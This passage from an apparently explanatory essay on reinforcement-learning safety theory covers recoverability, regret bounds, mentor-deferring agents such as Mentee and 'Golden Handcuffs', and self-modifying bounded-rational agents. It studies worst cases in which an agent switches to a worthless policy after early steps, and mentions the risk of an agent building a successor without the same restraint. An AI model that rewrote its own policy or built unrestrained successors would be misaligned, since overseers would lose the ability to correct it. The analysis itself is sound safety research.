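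Whether a mistake counts as repairable also depends on the discount sequence. Suppose that leaving is followed by only ten steps of zero reward, after which the agent can stay again. With γ = 0.9, the best value just after leaving is 0.9 × 0.9¹⁰, or 0.31. That is 0.59 below the value of having stayed, no matter how late the agent leaves, so even this environment is not recoverable. With the weights e^(−√k)/√k, the difference is about 0.044 at step 10,000 and 0.0045 at step 1,000,000, because ten steps are a shrinking share of the agent's horizon. Leike and colleagues point out that recoverability is a very strong assumption under geometric discounting, since the environment would have to let the agent recover faster and faster.

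Their theorem about regret, which requires recoverability, lets us identify what such an agent pursues. If its regret grows more slowly than time, the gap between its average reward from step 1 and the best possible average shrinks to zero. The agent can then be said to pursue long-run average reward, judged from the beginning and not just from wherever it has ended up. Its early losses still don't matter, but only because it can make later rewards as good as if those losses had never happened.

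Without recoverability, even an agent that is optimal from its first step can have regret that grows in proportion to time. Suppose staying gives a reward of 0.4 at every step, and leaving gives 1 once and then 0 forever. With γ = 0.5, leaving has a normalised value of 0.5 and staying has 0.4, so the optimal policy leaves immediately. After that, the agent gets 0.4 less at every step than if it had stayed. Leaving is still optimal under the agent's discounted utility function, so an observer who assumed it was maximising long-run average reward would be wrong about its goal.

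In a discussion of *Value Learning is only Asymptotically Safe*, one commenter doubts that anything better than asymptotic optimality is possible in general environments. Another replies that most actions that look reasonable have no important irreversible consequences, so it is enough to assume that some baseline policy never strays so far from the optimal course that returning would take too long. That seems plausible for ordinary actions, but an agent that tries everything will also take actions that look unreasonable. Cohen and colleagues compare the problem to raising children. Until a child can judge which risks to avoid, parents try to keep the child's surroundings nearly free of irreversible harm, so that a broken arm is possible but a broken neck is not.

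### Matching a mentor

The baseline policy can also be an advisor that the agent consults. In Kosoy's paper, the agent acts on its own only if, under every hypothesis it still takes seriously, the advisor might take the same action. Otherwise it delegates to the advisor. In her two mirror-image environments, one delegation is enough. The advisor never enters traps, so if it takes action a, the agent can rule out the environment where a is fatal and take a by itself from then on. The number of delegations grows no faster than the fourth root of the agent's expected lifetime, so the bound roughly doubles when the lifetime is 16 times as long. Her guarantee bounds regret, which counts entering a trap as a full loss.

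Cohen and colleagues cannot use this method, because their environments need not have finitely many states, and the agent may never be in the same state twice. Their agent, Mentee, lets a mentor do all its exploring. It defers to the mentor more often when it expects to learn more from watching. When it doesn't defer, it maximises expected reward under its current beliefs. If the horizon is bounded, the probability of deferring goes to zero, and in the limit Mentee's normalised value is at least as high as the mentor's would be from the same point.

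Mentee was tested on 10 × 10 grids with reward dispensers and with traps that gave a reward of −30 forever. The mentor knew where the traps were but otherwise moved at random. Over 20 simulations, Mentee collected more reward on average than Inq, BayesExp, Thompson sampling and the mentor, and it deferred to the mentor on about 7% of steps. The other three learners explored until they fell into traps.

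We can infer much less about an agent's utility from Mentee's guarantee than from asymptotic optimality. If the mentor's policy has a value of 0.6, an agent that achieves only 0.6 meets the guarantee whether the best alternative has a value of 0.7 or 0.9, so differences between rewards above the mentor's level need not affect its behaviour. Mentee itself tries to do better, but the theorem does not require it to. The guarantee also compares Mentee with the mentor from Mentee's current position. If Mentee fell into a trap while maximising expected reward, the guarantee would still hold, because the mentor could do no better from there. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that this could happen, and claim only that Mentee's exploration is safe.

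*Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (Ebtekar and Cohen, 2026) also tries to prevent such accidents. The true rewards lie between 0 and 1, but the agent's prior also allows for a reward of −L, where L is large. After a long run of good rewards, the agent has little to gain from trying anything new and a lot to lose. It hands control to a mentor whenever its expected value drops to −1 or below. If q is the probability it assigns to getting −L forever, its expected value is at most 1 − (L + 1)q, so it must defer once q reaches 2/(L + 1), which is 10% for L = 19 and 0.2% for L = 999.

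The safety proof reverses the idea behind the "Curiosity" theorem. The agent's universal prior includes environments that behave as usual until some event first happens and then give a reward of −L forever. Nothing the agent sees before the event is evidence against these environments. The prior gives such an environment more weight if a short program can recognise the event. If L is at least 2^(K + C), where K is the length of that program in bits and C is a constant, the reward-maximising part of the agent never triggers the event before a mentor does. Each extra bit in the program therefore doubles the required L.

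The agent also sometimes lets a randomly chosen mentor choose its action, so that it can learn from the mentors. Under the published schedule with γ = 0.9, mentors make about a fifth of the choices around step 1,000,000 and about 3% around step 1,000,000,000. Ebtekar and Cohen prove that the agent's value is close to or above its best mentor's on all but a vanishing share of steps. As with Mentee, both values are measured from the agent's current position.

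Rescaling the rewards normally makes no difference, but it does here because the agent's behaviour depends on the rewards and the prior together. Ebtekar and Cohen note that instead of adding −L, one could squeeze the true rewards into the top of the range that the prior allows, for example between 0.999 and 1 for L = 999. The rewards would rank as before, but the agent's beliefs about which rewards are possible would not shrink with them, so it would become more cautious. Its behaviour also reveals little about how it values simple events that no mentor has ever triggered, since the agent avoids the good ones along with the bad. Ebtekar and Cohen list this as a limitation, along with the impossibility of computing the agent exactly and the risk that it might build a successor without the same restraint.

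### Agents that change their own policy

An agent can also damage its future by changing itself. In *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify*, Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak (2020) study slightly imperfect agents that choose, at each step, both an action and the policy that will make the next choice. Everitt and colleagues had shown in 2016 that this freedom does not harm a perfectly rational agent, because it has no reason to choose a policy with different goals.

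Suppose first that the agent's discounted sum of rewards, seen from step 1, may fall short of the best by up to e. A loss of δ in the discounted sum starting at step t counts for only γᵗ⁻¹δ at step 1. The only limit on δ is therefore

δ ≤ e/γᵗ⁻¹

up to the largest possible sum, 1/(1−γ). This limit grows exponentially with t. With γ = 0.9 and e = 0.01, it is 0.01 at step 1, 0.09 at step 22 and 0.93 at step 44, and it reaches the maximum of 10 at step 67. An agent could thus collect a reward of 1 at each of its first 66 steps, then switch to a policy that earns nothing, and still be within 0.01 of the best sum at step 1. Heavier discounting makes this happen sooner. With γ = 0.5, the agent can lose everything from step 9 on.

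Suppose the agent optimises perfectly, but its reward function is wrong by up to e at each step. By the earlier argument about changed rewards, it loses at most 2e in normalised value, or 2e/(1−γ) in the discounted sum. With the same numbers, the maximum loss is 0.2 out of a possible 10, both at step 1 and at step 1,000. Tětek and colleagues also prove bounds on the loss from errors in the agent's beliefs or discount factor, and these bounds don't grow with time.

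The two cases differ in when the agent has to meet its standard. The agent with the wrong rewards does its best by them at every step, and so does each successor it chooses, so its error never exceeds the original one. The agent that is allowed a shortfall has to meet the limit only at step 1, when late losses weigh almost nothing. The definitions imply that a fixed policy could deteriorate in the same way if nobody checked its value after step 1. An agent that had to stay within e of the best sum at every step could never lose more than e. These are worst cases, with unlimited self-modification and nobody to correct the agent, and Tětek and colleagues don't claim that every such agent will behave this badly.

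Self-modification also raises a question about what counts as the agent's current position. Suppose the agent irrevocably switches to a policy that always presses the grey button, which pays nothing. If the other buttons still count as available, its gap is large at every later step, so it is not asymptotically optimal. Tětek and colleagues take this view when they compare the new policy with the one the agent started with. But if the switch counts as an event in the environment, the agent has trapped itself. Nothing it can still do would earn more, so its gap is zero.
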